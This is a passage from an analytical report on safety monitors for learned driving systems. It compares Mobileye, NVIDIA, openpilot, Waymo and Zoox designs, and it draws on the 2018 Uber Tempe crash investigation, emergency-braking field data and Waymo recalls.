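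NVIDIA plans more separation for Level 4. Soares, in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, describes a future robotaxi with redundant computers and with cameras, radar and LiDAR. Se lists the planned equipment as two computers, 14 cameras, nine radars and one LiDAR. The second computer would remove the shared chip as a single point of failure, but the two stacks could still use the same trained detector.

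### What the CLA's five stars measure

The European testing organisation Euro NCAP gave the CLA five stars and the highest overall score of the 49 models it tested in 2025. NVIDIA presents the result as evidence for its two-stack design, and Kani attributes part of the result to that design.

The overall score combines four categories. Two of them, vulnerable road users and safety assistance, include functions such as automatic emergency braking and lane keeping. The score also depends on how well the body, belts and airbags protect people in a crash, so a car can gain points without any change to its software.

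Even the braking results do not show how much the classical stack contributed. When the car stops in front of a dummy pedestrian, the end-to-end network may have braked, the classical stack may have overruled it, or a separate emergency braking function may have activated. The car earns the same points in each case. If the network braked correctly in every test, the car would have scored just as well without the classical stack. To measure the stack's contribution, testers would have to find scenes in which this network fails and run them with the stack on and off.

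Kani also lists certificates. NVIDIA's operating system conforms to ASIL D, and the testing company TÜV Rheinland assessed the driving software against UN safety requirements for complex electronic systems. An operating system that meets ASIL D can help keep the two stacks from interfering with each other, but it is not evidence that the classical stack catches the network's mistakes.

### Mobileye's Primary, Guardian and Fallback

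Mobileye's *True Redundancy* divides perception into two subsystems, one with only cameras and one with radar and LiDAR. Each subsystem must build a complete model of the surroundings, whereas in many cars each sensor contributes part of one shared model. The car then needs a rule for when the subsystems disagree.

At a trade fair in 2025, Mobileye chief executive Amnon Shashua considered a car that brakes whenever its camera, radar or LiDAR requests it. Such a car is three times as likely to brake unnecessarily as one that relies on a single sensor (Driving Vision News, *Mobileye CEO Presentation*, 2025). A majority vote avoids this but misses more obstacles than braking on any one sensor's request. The table assumes that each sensor misses one obstacle in 1,000, requests needless braking in one clear situation in 1,000, and fails independently of the others.

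| Rule | Missed obstacles | Needless braking |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Brake if any of three requests it | 1 in a billion | 3 in 1,000 |
| Brake if at least two request it | 3 in a million | 3 in a million |

A majority vote doesn't work if no two answers match, and three systems may place the edge of a lane in three slightly different positions. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz propose a rule for such cases in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*. A *Primary* system proposes an answer and a *Guardian* checks whether it is valid. The car uses the Primary's answer if the Guardian accepts it, and otherwise uses the answer of a third system, the *Fallback*.

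The arrangement gives a wrong result in only three cases:

- The Primary is wrong and the Guardian accepts its answer.
- The Primary is wrong, the Guardian rejects its answer, and the Fallback is wrong too.
- The Primary is right, the Guardian rejects its answer by mistake, and the Fallback is wrong.

Each case requires two failures. If every system fails with probability ε and the failures are independent, the probabilities of the three cases add up to 3ε² − 2ε³, as in a majority vote. In the slides' example, each system fails once in 1,000 hours. If each hour counts as one decision, the combination would fail about once in 333,000 hours.

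False interventions disrupt driving less here than with a supervisor that can only brake. If the Guardian wrongly rejects a good path, the car follows the Fallback's path and drives on. However, the manufacturer has to build a second system that can drive. Mobileye (2024) describes both the Primary and the Fallback as complete self-driving systems.

It is less clear whether the Guardian is a conventional monitor, because Mobileye defines it by its role and does not rule out machine learning. The clearly conventional parts are the RSS rules and other explicit calculations, such as the time until contact. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz also mention an extra output of their perception network that issues driving commands directly. They accept it as a redundant component that may fail fairly often. But it shares a network with object detection, so an object missing from that network's internal representation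 could be missing from both outputs.

### The multiplication behind Mobileye's failure rate

Shashua uses a rough calculation in Mobileye's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale* to explain why the company wants separate subsystems. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year and have about six million accidents with injuries. At an assumed average of 10 miles per hour, that is one such accident per 50,000 hours of driving.

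He then imagines 100,000 robotaxis that each drive five hours a day, for a daily total of 500,000 hours. If they had accidents a tenth as often as people, the fleet would have one every day. At a hundredth of the human rate it would have roughly one a week, and at a thousandth, one a quarter. Shashua considers this last rate, one accident in 50 million hours, the minimum standard for a large fleet. Even collecting that much driving data would be unwieldy.

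His solution is to multiply the failure probabilities of the two subsystems, which he compares to an iPhone and an Android phone in the same pocket, unlikely to crash at the same moment. Mobileye states on its safety methodology page that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two subsystems' probabilities, and that each can therefore be validated against a much lower target. If each hour counts as one trial, a subsystem would need to fail no more than once in about 7,100 hours, because 7,100 × 7,100 is roughly 50 million. Demonstrating this takes 21,000 hours of driving, which a hundred test cars can complete in nine days.

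This shortcut is very sensitive to shared causes of failure. If just 1% of each subsystem's failures have a cause that also defeats the other, such as dense spray behind a lorry, both fail together about once in 710,000 hours, some 70 times as often as the target allows. If each subsystem failed a tenth as often but the shared 1% remained, they would still fail together at about seven times the permitted rate.

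Mobileye has defended the assumption that camera and LiDAR errors are approximately independent. An older press article on MacSurfer quotes its argument that the two sensors make different kinds of mistakes in bad weather. The camera may miss an object, while the LiDAR may report a nonexistent object because particles in the air reflect its beams. But rain and fog can also keep the LiDAR from detecting a solid obstacle that the camera misses. The article adds that the safety researcher Philip Koopman praised Mobileye for stating its assumptions openly but doubted the independence assumption.

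The multiplication dates from the 2017 paper by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, and Mobileye's later explanations still give no measured rate of joint failures. Mobileye could estimate one by driving both subsystems over the same roads and counting the objects that neither detected. Mobileye's stated minimum safety level has also changed. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) requires that failures be no more frequent than with human drivers and that the company also eliminate unreasonable risk. Shashua had earlier calculated that a fleet that only matched human drivers would have ten injury accidents a day.

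### openpilot's limits on steering and acceleration

Comma.ai's driver-assistance system, openpilot, has a much simpler safety layer, and its code is public. A learned model steers the car along its lane and controls its speed, and the driver has to pay attention throughout. The model's commands pass through the *panda*, a small device between openpilot's computer and the car's data network. According to *Welcome to panda*, the safety rules are part of the program on the device's own microcontroller.

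The program enforces two requirements that comma.ai sets out in *Safety*. The driver must be able to retake control at once, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react.

For the first requirement, the panda keeps a variable called "controls_allowed". It becomes true when the driver switches on cruise control and false when the driver cancels it or presses the brake pedal. While it is false, the panda does not pass on control commands, whatever the learned model outputs.

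For the second, the panda limits the commands themselves, following ISO standards for lane keeping and cruise control. With the strongest steering allowed, the car takes 0.9 seconds to move one metre sideways. If its sideways acceleration stays constant, it will have moved 2.8 metres after 1.5 seconds, most of a lane. An alert driver can correct this in time, but one looking at a phone may not.

In *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, comma.ai claims that none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network. Users may therefore replace the model, as long as they don't change the panda code or the driver monitoring. comma.ai credits the conventional layer with an unusually large share of the system's safety, which is reasonable only because the layer has so little to do. The company argues that doing nothing is always safe at Level 2. The panda never has to detect a pedestrian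 or find a safe path, because the driver is responsible for both.

Like other command limiters, the panda therefore gives uneven coverage. It stops violent commands but passes on wrong ones within its limits, such as holding speed towards a stationary lorry or drifting steadily into the next lane. The driver must notice these errors to prevent a crash, so safety also depends on the camera that monitors the driver's attention.

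The limits can also block correct commands. If a bend needs more steering than the panda allows, the car will run wide and the driver has to help. The documentation does not report how often this happens.

Independence is easier to assess here than in the other systems. The panda has its own processor and does not use camera images, so it cannot share the model's errors in perceiving the road. It does rely on signals from the car, such as the brake pedal signal. Anyone can read the code and run its tests, and a modified version that changes the safety code must still pass all the tests. The company states that it follows ISO 26262 guidelines and tests each release in simulation, on hardware and in cars, but it gives no warranty.

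### Trajectory checks in robotaxis

A robotaxi has no driver to take over in difficult cases, so its safety layer has to interpret more of the scene. Waymo and Zoox both describe separate checks of the planned path that use machine learning.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an independent layer in the car that checks every path the learned driver generates against physical limits and traffic laws, and calls it a "hard backstop". Waymo also calls the layer "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning among its techniques. The layer is therefore a learned check of explicit rules, and evidence about it is of little use for judging conventional monitors.

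Waymo's validation layer may not be fully independent of the driver it checks. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), an earlier Waymo post, describes one part of the company's large foundation model that produces both the paths and the signals for validating them. If that part fails to represent a cyclist, it may produce a path through the cyclist and signals that make the path look clear. The layer may have other inputs that would reveal the mistake. Neither post specifies those inputs, which computers and training data the layer shares with the driver, or what the car does after the layer rejects a path.

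Waymo evaluates its driver with a "Critic", a model that searches driving records for bad behaviour and derives from the same foundation model as the driver. If Waymo used the Critic to count the errors that the validation layer should have caught, it might miss errors in situations that the driver, the validation layer and the Critic all handle poorly, and the coverage figure would be too high. Waymo reports fewer than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as for human drivers, but this claim, like the CLA's star rating, is about the whole car and service.

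Zoox, which builds robotaxis without a steering wheel, separates the check further from the main driving system. According to The Next Web (2026), Zoox's collision checker has its own perception and can veto a path planned by the main system. In a job advertisement, *Senior/Staff Software Engineer*, Zoox writes that this perception processes raw sensor data with geometric algorithms and deep learning. It looks for obstacles along the intended path and has to work with little computing power.

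*Zoox Non-ML and Hybrid-ML Perception Techniques*, an unofficial compilation by kvynlim, describes two separate backups that Zoox uses. One uses only geometry to find obstructions in the path, and the other is a learned system that estimates the probability of a collision from any direction. If this is accurate, the geometric backup is a conventional monitor in a working robotaxi, with a learned one beside it for dangers such as a car approaching from the side.

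Zoox judges the safety of the whole system, including the software, the vehicle and the people who support the fleet. Because the vehicle has no controls for a test driver, the company relied more on simulation and analysis than on miles driven, Zoox vice president Qi Hommes told Axios (*How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe*, 2026). Zoox compares the result with a benchmark for human drivers. It builds this benchmark from US crash and mileage data and adjusts it to the mix of fast and slow roads where its robotaxis are meant to drive, according to *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), CleanTechnica's reprint of the company's own text.

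Such a comparison can show that a robotaxi is safe enough, but not whether the learned driver or the checker makes it so. A good learned driver with a weak checker can have the same crash rate as a poor one with a strong checker, but only in the second case has the manufacturer relaxed the requirement on the learned component. Zoox also keeps a set of rare scenes in which the robotaxi must avoid a collision at least as well as a competent human. Running those scenes with the checker on and then off would give a first estimate of the checker's coverage.

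An older research project, *SafetyNet* (2021), added a rule-based fallback layer to a learned planner and compared the planner's performance in simulation with and without the layer. The layer replaced the planned path if, for example, it left the drivable surface, touched the predicted position of another road user or required an impossible steering movement. The layer reduced collisions by 95% and close calls by 40%.

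With the safety layer, needlessly passive behaviour, such as driving too slowly, rose by 29.5%, but uncomfortable braking fell by 92%. Collisions stayed close to zero at every stage of the planner's training. In the CARLA experiment with an immature driver, by contrast, coverage fell as training went on. A checker that works from a reliable list of objects is less likely to lose coverage in this way, but a real car's list may be incomplete.

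### The case against hand-written layers

Tesla, Wayve and Waabi rely more heavily on the learned model. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) describes their systems as end-to-end networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, and Tesla uses only cameras. An end-to-end network can still have a safety layer, as NVIDIA's design does. Developers disagree about how much engineers should constrain the driving by hand.

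A hand-written layer usually works from a simplified description of the scene. Se explains that older systems, with separate programs for perception, prediction and planning, discard information early, so ambiguity in the original images never reaches the planner. A learned driver might recognise from a cyclist's posture that she is about to let a car pass. A monitor that receives only her position and speed will predict a collision and brake, overriding the learned driver's better judgement.

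The number of rules also grows as engineers add exceptions. A lorry that blocks a lane may force a car to cross a solid line, so the rule against crossing it needs an exception, and the exception needs conditions for oncoming traffic, bends and local law. Huang argues that a car should reason through rare situations instead of relying on engineers to define each one beforehand. Even Waymo, which insists on a validation layer, wants data to determine what is relevant "rather than brittle human priors", and says its early collection of specialised modules was impossible to maintain at scale.

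The argument against a conventional safety layer becomes stronger as the network improves, because the layer's false interventions can eventually cause more crashes than the layer prevents. A developer that expects its network to reach that point soon has little reason to spend years refining the layer's rules.

Mobileye objects that more data will not remove every error. According to slides by Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, a network trained to imitate people reproduces common behavior even when it is incorrect. Most drivers roll slowly past a stop sign, so the network learns to do the same. A rule that requires a full stop corrects this. Another remedy is to remove bad driving from the training examples, as NVIDIA does, according to Kani.

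Their other objection is to networks that learn from all sensors at once. In an artificial example, two sensors are easy to interpret and a third is hard, and each is wrong in a share ε of cases. Once the network has learned to use an easy sensor, it is right in almost every case and can learn about the hard sensor only from the few that remain. Learning to use the hard sensor then takes about 1/ε times as long as it would separately, or 1,000 times as long if ε is 0.001. Training a separate system for each sensor and combining their outputs by vote avoids the delay. However, the argument only supports using separate systems, which can all be learned, and it again assumes that their errors are independent.

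Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. He said that even the largest models still hallucinate and that a car cannot start over after a mistake. Waymo has tried such systems, so he has some evidence for this view, but the company has not published the results. Axios notes that strict standards would favour Waymo, which has a long head start, and that faster progress in AI could still prove the company wrong.

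Neither side cites a comparison of the same network on real roads with and without a hand-written layer. A manufacturer could safely gather part of this evidence by installing the layer without control of the brakes and recording each time it would have intervened. If the car then drove on without difficulty, the intervention would probably have been unnecessary. A few million hours of such records would give a good estimate of how often the layer would intervene unnecessarily, but would contain few errors from which to measure coverage.

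## What crash investigations and field data show

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own automated driving system. Volvo's emergency braking might have stopped the car, but it was off whenever Uber's system was driving.

### Detected but never recognised

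The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's records. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the road was dry and had street lighting, and the car was travelling at about 45 mph (20 m/s). The table shows how Uber's system classified the woman and what path it predicted for her.

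| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Unknown object (LiDAR) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 mph | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
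| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Radar detected the woman from more than 100 metres away, and the system tracked her until the impact. But each time her classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was moving sideways. It then assumed a goal typical of the new class, such as following the lane for a bicycle in a traffic lane. The system had no such default goal for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict their path only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, which it never did with her.

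The changing labels look like mistakes by a learned component, but discarding the positions was a design decision. A program that kept one track for "something solid moving across the road", however it classified the object, could have predicted the collision several seconds earlier.

A monitor that responded only to objects already in the car's lane would have done less well. The pedestrian was partly in the lane 1.5 seconds before impact, when the car was about 28 metres away, based on its recorded speeds. Tempe police determined that the car could brake at 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s². With half a second for the brakes to respond, it would have needed 31 metres to stop, so it would still have reached her position at about 7 m/s (26 km/h).

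### A second without braking

Uber's system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but, by design, took no evasive action for the next second. This delay, which Uber called *action suppression*, gave the system time to check the hazard and look for another path, and gave the operator time to take over. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber had introduced the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently.

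After that second, the system could decelerate at no more than 7 m/s², and deceleration could increase no faster than 5 m/s³, so reaching the maximum took at least 1.4 seconds. If braking within these limits could still prevent a crash, the car braked. If the system recognised the danger too late for that, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to soften an impact.

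In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h). The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

Removing the delay alone would have made little difference. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres away and most of the useful braking time had already passed. If the car had started braking at once but kept to both limits, it would still have hit her at roughly 15 m/s (54 km/h). With full braking and half a second for the brakes to respond, the impact speed would have been about 12 m/s (43 km/h).

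Uber relied on the operator to supervise the driving system. She had spent about a third of the driving time looking down towards the centre console, including five of the last six seconds before the crash, and her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB gives her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and lists Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

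The investigation report also describes the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation that usually works. She had completed this route 73 times with the system driving. A human supervisor is therefore not independent of the learned component, since attention tends to fade as the component gets better. Uber had made this problem worse in the autumn of 2017 by reducing the crew from two people to one.

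### Why Uber switched off the Volvo's emergency braking

Volvo's system, called City Safety, could warn the driver and brake for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. It was active when a person drove the car and switched off automatically when Uber's system took over. Volvo and Uber gave the investigators two reasons:

- Volvo's radar and the radars Uber had added worked on the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misinterpret the other's signals.
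- The brake module had no rule for deciding which system had priority if both sent a command.

A dependent failure analysis is meant to find these two kinds of problem, the first being interference between two channels and the second a missing arbiter. Switching off one channel solves both problems but also removes the protection it provided, which Uber's own system did not fully replace. The NTSB found that Uber's system was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than the one it displaced.

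Uber had fixed both problems by the time it resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash. It had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo which system takes priority when, and City Safety then stayed on during automated driving. Uber also removed action suppression, allowed the car to brake hard even when braking could only reduce the impact, and raised the jerk limit, which caps how fast braking builds up, from 5 to 20 m/s³.

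### What the Volvo might have done

Volvo simulated how City Safety would have reacted. Nobody knew exactly how the woman would have moved if the car had slowed, so Volvo ran 20 variations of her walking speed and angle. In the simulation, the system detected her at 50 metres, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the original impact and braked 1.4 seconds before it. The car missed her in 17 variations, because it arrived late enough for her to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

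The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that the pedestrian walked in a straight line at constant speed. According to the NTSB, City Safety could avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians at up to 43 mph, and the Uber car was going slightly faster than that when the simulated braking began.

However, a physical test supports the result. Thatcham Research in Britain drove the same model at the same speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, in conditions meant to match the crash. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

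The second channel would therefore probably have prevented this death or at least made the impact much less severe. The 20 runs are versions of one scene, so 17 out of 20 does not mean a coverage of 85%.

The simulation also left out the risk of radar interference, which was why City Safety was off. With both sets of radars transmitting on the same frequencies, City Safety might have missed the woman or braked for nonexistent objects. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and a reconstruction of one night cannot show how often a second channel would have braked unnecessarily on the other trips.

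Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018. This version recognised the woman as a pedestrian at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. By then, though, the engineers had had six months to correct the behaviour that failed in this scene, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle a different one.

### Emergency braking on American roads

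Far more data exist on automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars, which works as a last-moment supervisor for a human driver. The largest body of evidence comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and the US government pool their data. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) covers 98 million vehicles of model years 2015 to 2023 from nine manufacturers. The analysts matched each vehicle's equipment with police crash reports from 16 states and found 7.7 million vehicles that had been in a crash, 2.1 million of them in crashes of a relevant type.

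The analysts did not know how far each car had driven, so they could not calculate crashes per mile. Instead they compared the number of crashes in which a car hit the vehicle in front with the number in which it was hit from behind. Emergency braking should make the first kind less likely but should not affect the second, so the second number indicates how much the cars are out in traffic. The counts below are from PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), an earlier analysis of the same data.

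| | Hit the vehicle in front | Hit from behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With emergency braking | 115,248 | 364,432 | 0.32 |
| Without | 467,649 | 618,350 | 0.76 |

The first ratio is 58% lower than the second. Part of this gap has other causes, for instance because newer cars crash less anyway. After the analysts had corrected for model year, driver age, weather and other factors, a reduction of 49% remained. The later study breaks this down by injury and gives separate figures for systems that also brake for pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles:

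| Severity | Fewer rear-end crashes | Fewer crashes with people outside vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes studied | 49.1% | 8.5% |
| Moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 7.9% |
| Serious or fatal injury | 41.8% | 10.0% |

For people outside vehicles, the first row covers only crashes with at least a possible injury, because police reports miss many of the others. The figures in this column are also much less certain. The 95% confidence interval is 3.6% to 13.2% for the 8.5% figure, compared with 48.5% to 49.7% for the 49.1% figure.

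The lower figure for serious and fatal rear-end crashes is a little surprising. The study counts a serious crash as prevented if braking makes it a minor one, so one might expect the largest effect there. Perhaps many of the worst crashes happen at speeds where the system brakes too late. But PARTS also found that, across all rear-end crashes, emergency braking was less effective on roads with low speed limits, so speed can't be the whole explanation.

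Emergency braking reduced rear-end crashes by 45.5% in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 51.6% in those from 2021 to 2023. Because few recent cars lack emergency braking and can serve as a comparison, the analysts had to assume that the general improvement from one model year to the next continued after 2019 as it had before. The estimated reduction in crashes with people outside vehicles was also larger for newer cars, but the difference could be due to chance.

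### From human drivers to learned ones

If a learned driver had the same mix of errors as these human drivers, a monitor with 49% coverage would allow it to make about twice as many errors that lead to rear-end crashes as it could without a monitor. Coverage of 8.5% would allow only about 9% more errors that endanger pedestrians and cyclists. Both increases are far below the factor of 10 or 100 that coverage of 90% or 99% would give.

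These figures do not transfer directly to a learned driver, and they may overstate or understate the benefit of a monitor. A person often hits the car in front after looking away for a few seconds, and radar handles this error well because it does not depend on the driver's attention. A learned driver does not look away, but is more likely to fail on an unusual object or in bad light, which may also be hard for the monitor. PARTS found that emergency braking prevented a smaller share of rear-end crashes in darkness, in bad weather, on wet roads and in bends. It also seemed less effective when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, bus or large truck, although the numbers for these were small.

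On the other hand, a supervisor built for a robotaxi could have better sensors than an ordinary car and be allowed to brake earlier. The study also counted every car that left the factory with the system, including those whose drivers had turned it off, so it understates how effective the system is when on. However, every car with emergency braking also had a collision warning. Some of the 49% therefore comes from drivers who heard the warning and braked themselves, and a driverless car would not get that part of the benefit.

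The figures also do not apply to purely conventional monitors. Many emergency braking systems now recognise vehicles and pedestrians with trained networks, and PARTS does not separate these systems from those that use only hand-written rules. The improvement over the model years may come partly from better learned perception.

In simulations of the Tempe crash, a Volvo with working sensors avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 runs, while automatic braking across a whole fleet prevented about one pedestrian crash in twelve. The fleet figure covers weaker systems, people who step out too late for any brakes to help, and weather that no test track reproduces. Car models that failed the US government's braking tests also prevented fewer rear-end crashes on the road, but track tests are more useful for comparing systems than for predicting how many crashes a system will prevent.

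### Why needless braking is hard to find in crash data

A car that brakes for no reason usually just annoys its passengers, and there is no police report. If the car behind runs into it, the report will probably record an ordinary rear-end crash. PARTS had no data on whether emergency braking had activated in any of the crashes, so it cannot separate crashes caused by false braking from the rest.

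Needless braking could even make the system look more effective than it is. The method measures exposure by counting crashes in which a car is hit from behind, which assumes that emergency braking does not affect their number. Suppose the system prevents 46.5% of crashes in which a car hits the vehicle ahead, but its sudden braking causes 5% more crashes in which the car is hit from behind. The ratio would then be 0.535 / 1.05, or 0.51, and the study would report a 49% reduction. PARTS acknowledges that these crashes may be an imperfect control, but the size of any error is unknown.

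Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars were in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of these, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Some of the test cars may have braked unexpectedly, but Uber's records would look the same if the drivers behind had been distracted.

The clearest evidence from Uber is that fear of false alarms led the company to delay braking by one second in real emergencies. Uber later removed the delay and told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the cars were then driving no faster than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

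### Robotaxi recalls

Recalls show which errors robotaxis still make after all their safety layers have done their work. In the United States, companies report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. For robotaxis the remedy is usually a software update that the operator installs itself. Waymo's recalls from 2024 to 2026 include errors of very different kinds:

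| Recall | What the car might do | Would a monitor for solid obstacles help? |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Hit a pole standing in the drivable area | Probably |
| 2025 | Hit a gate or chain | Probably for gates, less certainly for chains |
| 2025 | Drive on past a school bus with flashing red lights | No |
| 2026 | Slow down for a flooded lane but not stop | Probably not |
| 2026 | Enter a motorway construction zone at speed | Only if something solid is in the way, and perhaps too late |

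**Poles, gates and chains.** NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* describes the first defect as an insufficient ability to avoid poles and similar permanent objects. The second recall covered 1,212 vehicles, according to NHTSA (2025), and Waymo had updated all of them by 26 December 2024. InsideEVs reports seven collisions with gates and chains by the time the regulator opened its investigation in May 2024 and nine more by the end of that year, and nobody was hurt in any of these collisions.

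A LiDAR monitor should detect a pole or a solid gate without having to identify it. At 5 m/s (18 km/h), a plausible speed at the entrance to a car park, a car needs less than five metres to stop. A chain is harder to detect because it is only a few centimetres thick and can hang between two laser beams. A scanner on the roof may also miss low objects within a few metres of the car.

It is unclear whether Waymo's cars failed to detect the gates or detected them but treated them as passable. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* lists the cause only as "NR". If the cars did detect the gates, a separate monitor would have needed the authority to override their decision to drive on, and it would then also have stopped them for harmless objects such as an overhanging twig.

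American drivers must generally stop for a school bus while its red lights flash, because children may be crossing. Waymo knew of 12 citations for violations of this rule between 25 September and 14 November 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, the old software could give more weight to not holding up other vehicles than to staying stopped. An obstacle monitor would have allowed the car to proceed, because the road ahead was clear.

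A hand-written rule might have caught this error. The description of the remedy suggests that the car had detected the bus but then prioritised wrongly. If so, a check that forbids moving while the perception system reports flashing red lights would have caught it. Because that check depends on learned perception, it would fail if the network did not detect the lights.

**Flooded lanes.** According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's car might slow but not stop on faster roads after detecting a flooded lane that was possibly too deep to drive through. Standing water has no steep surface for an obstacle monitor to detect. Because the car's perception had again detected the hazard, a simple rule to stop whenever it reports such a lane could have helped, though the car would also have stopped more often for shallow puddles. NHTSA records that Waymo first restricted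 driving in bad weather and updated its maps while it was still developing a final remedy. These changes made the operational design domain smaller.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons why a car might drive into a motorway construction zone. The car may give too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or it may fail to recognise the zone. A rule that uses the car's own perception could correct the first error, but correcting the second requires another way of recognising the zone, such as a current list of roadworks.

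An obstacle monitor would intervene only once a barrier or machine was in the car's path. At 65 mph (29 m/s), a car that takes half a second to respond and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 85 metres to stop, which is beyond the 75-metre range for which Bansal and colleagues could guarantee detection.

The table does not show that an obstacle monitor covers two-fifths of a robotaxi's errors, because a recall describes a type of error, not how often it occurs, and all five recalls come from one company. The recalls also leave out errors that were caught in time. Waymo describes a separate layer that checks every planned path, and when that layer stops a car before it hits an obstacle, there is no collision to report. Recalls therefore probably underrepresent the errors that monitors catch well.
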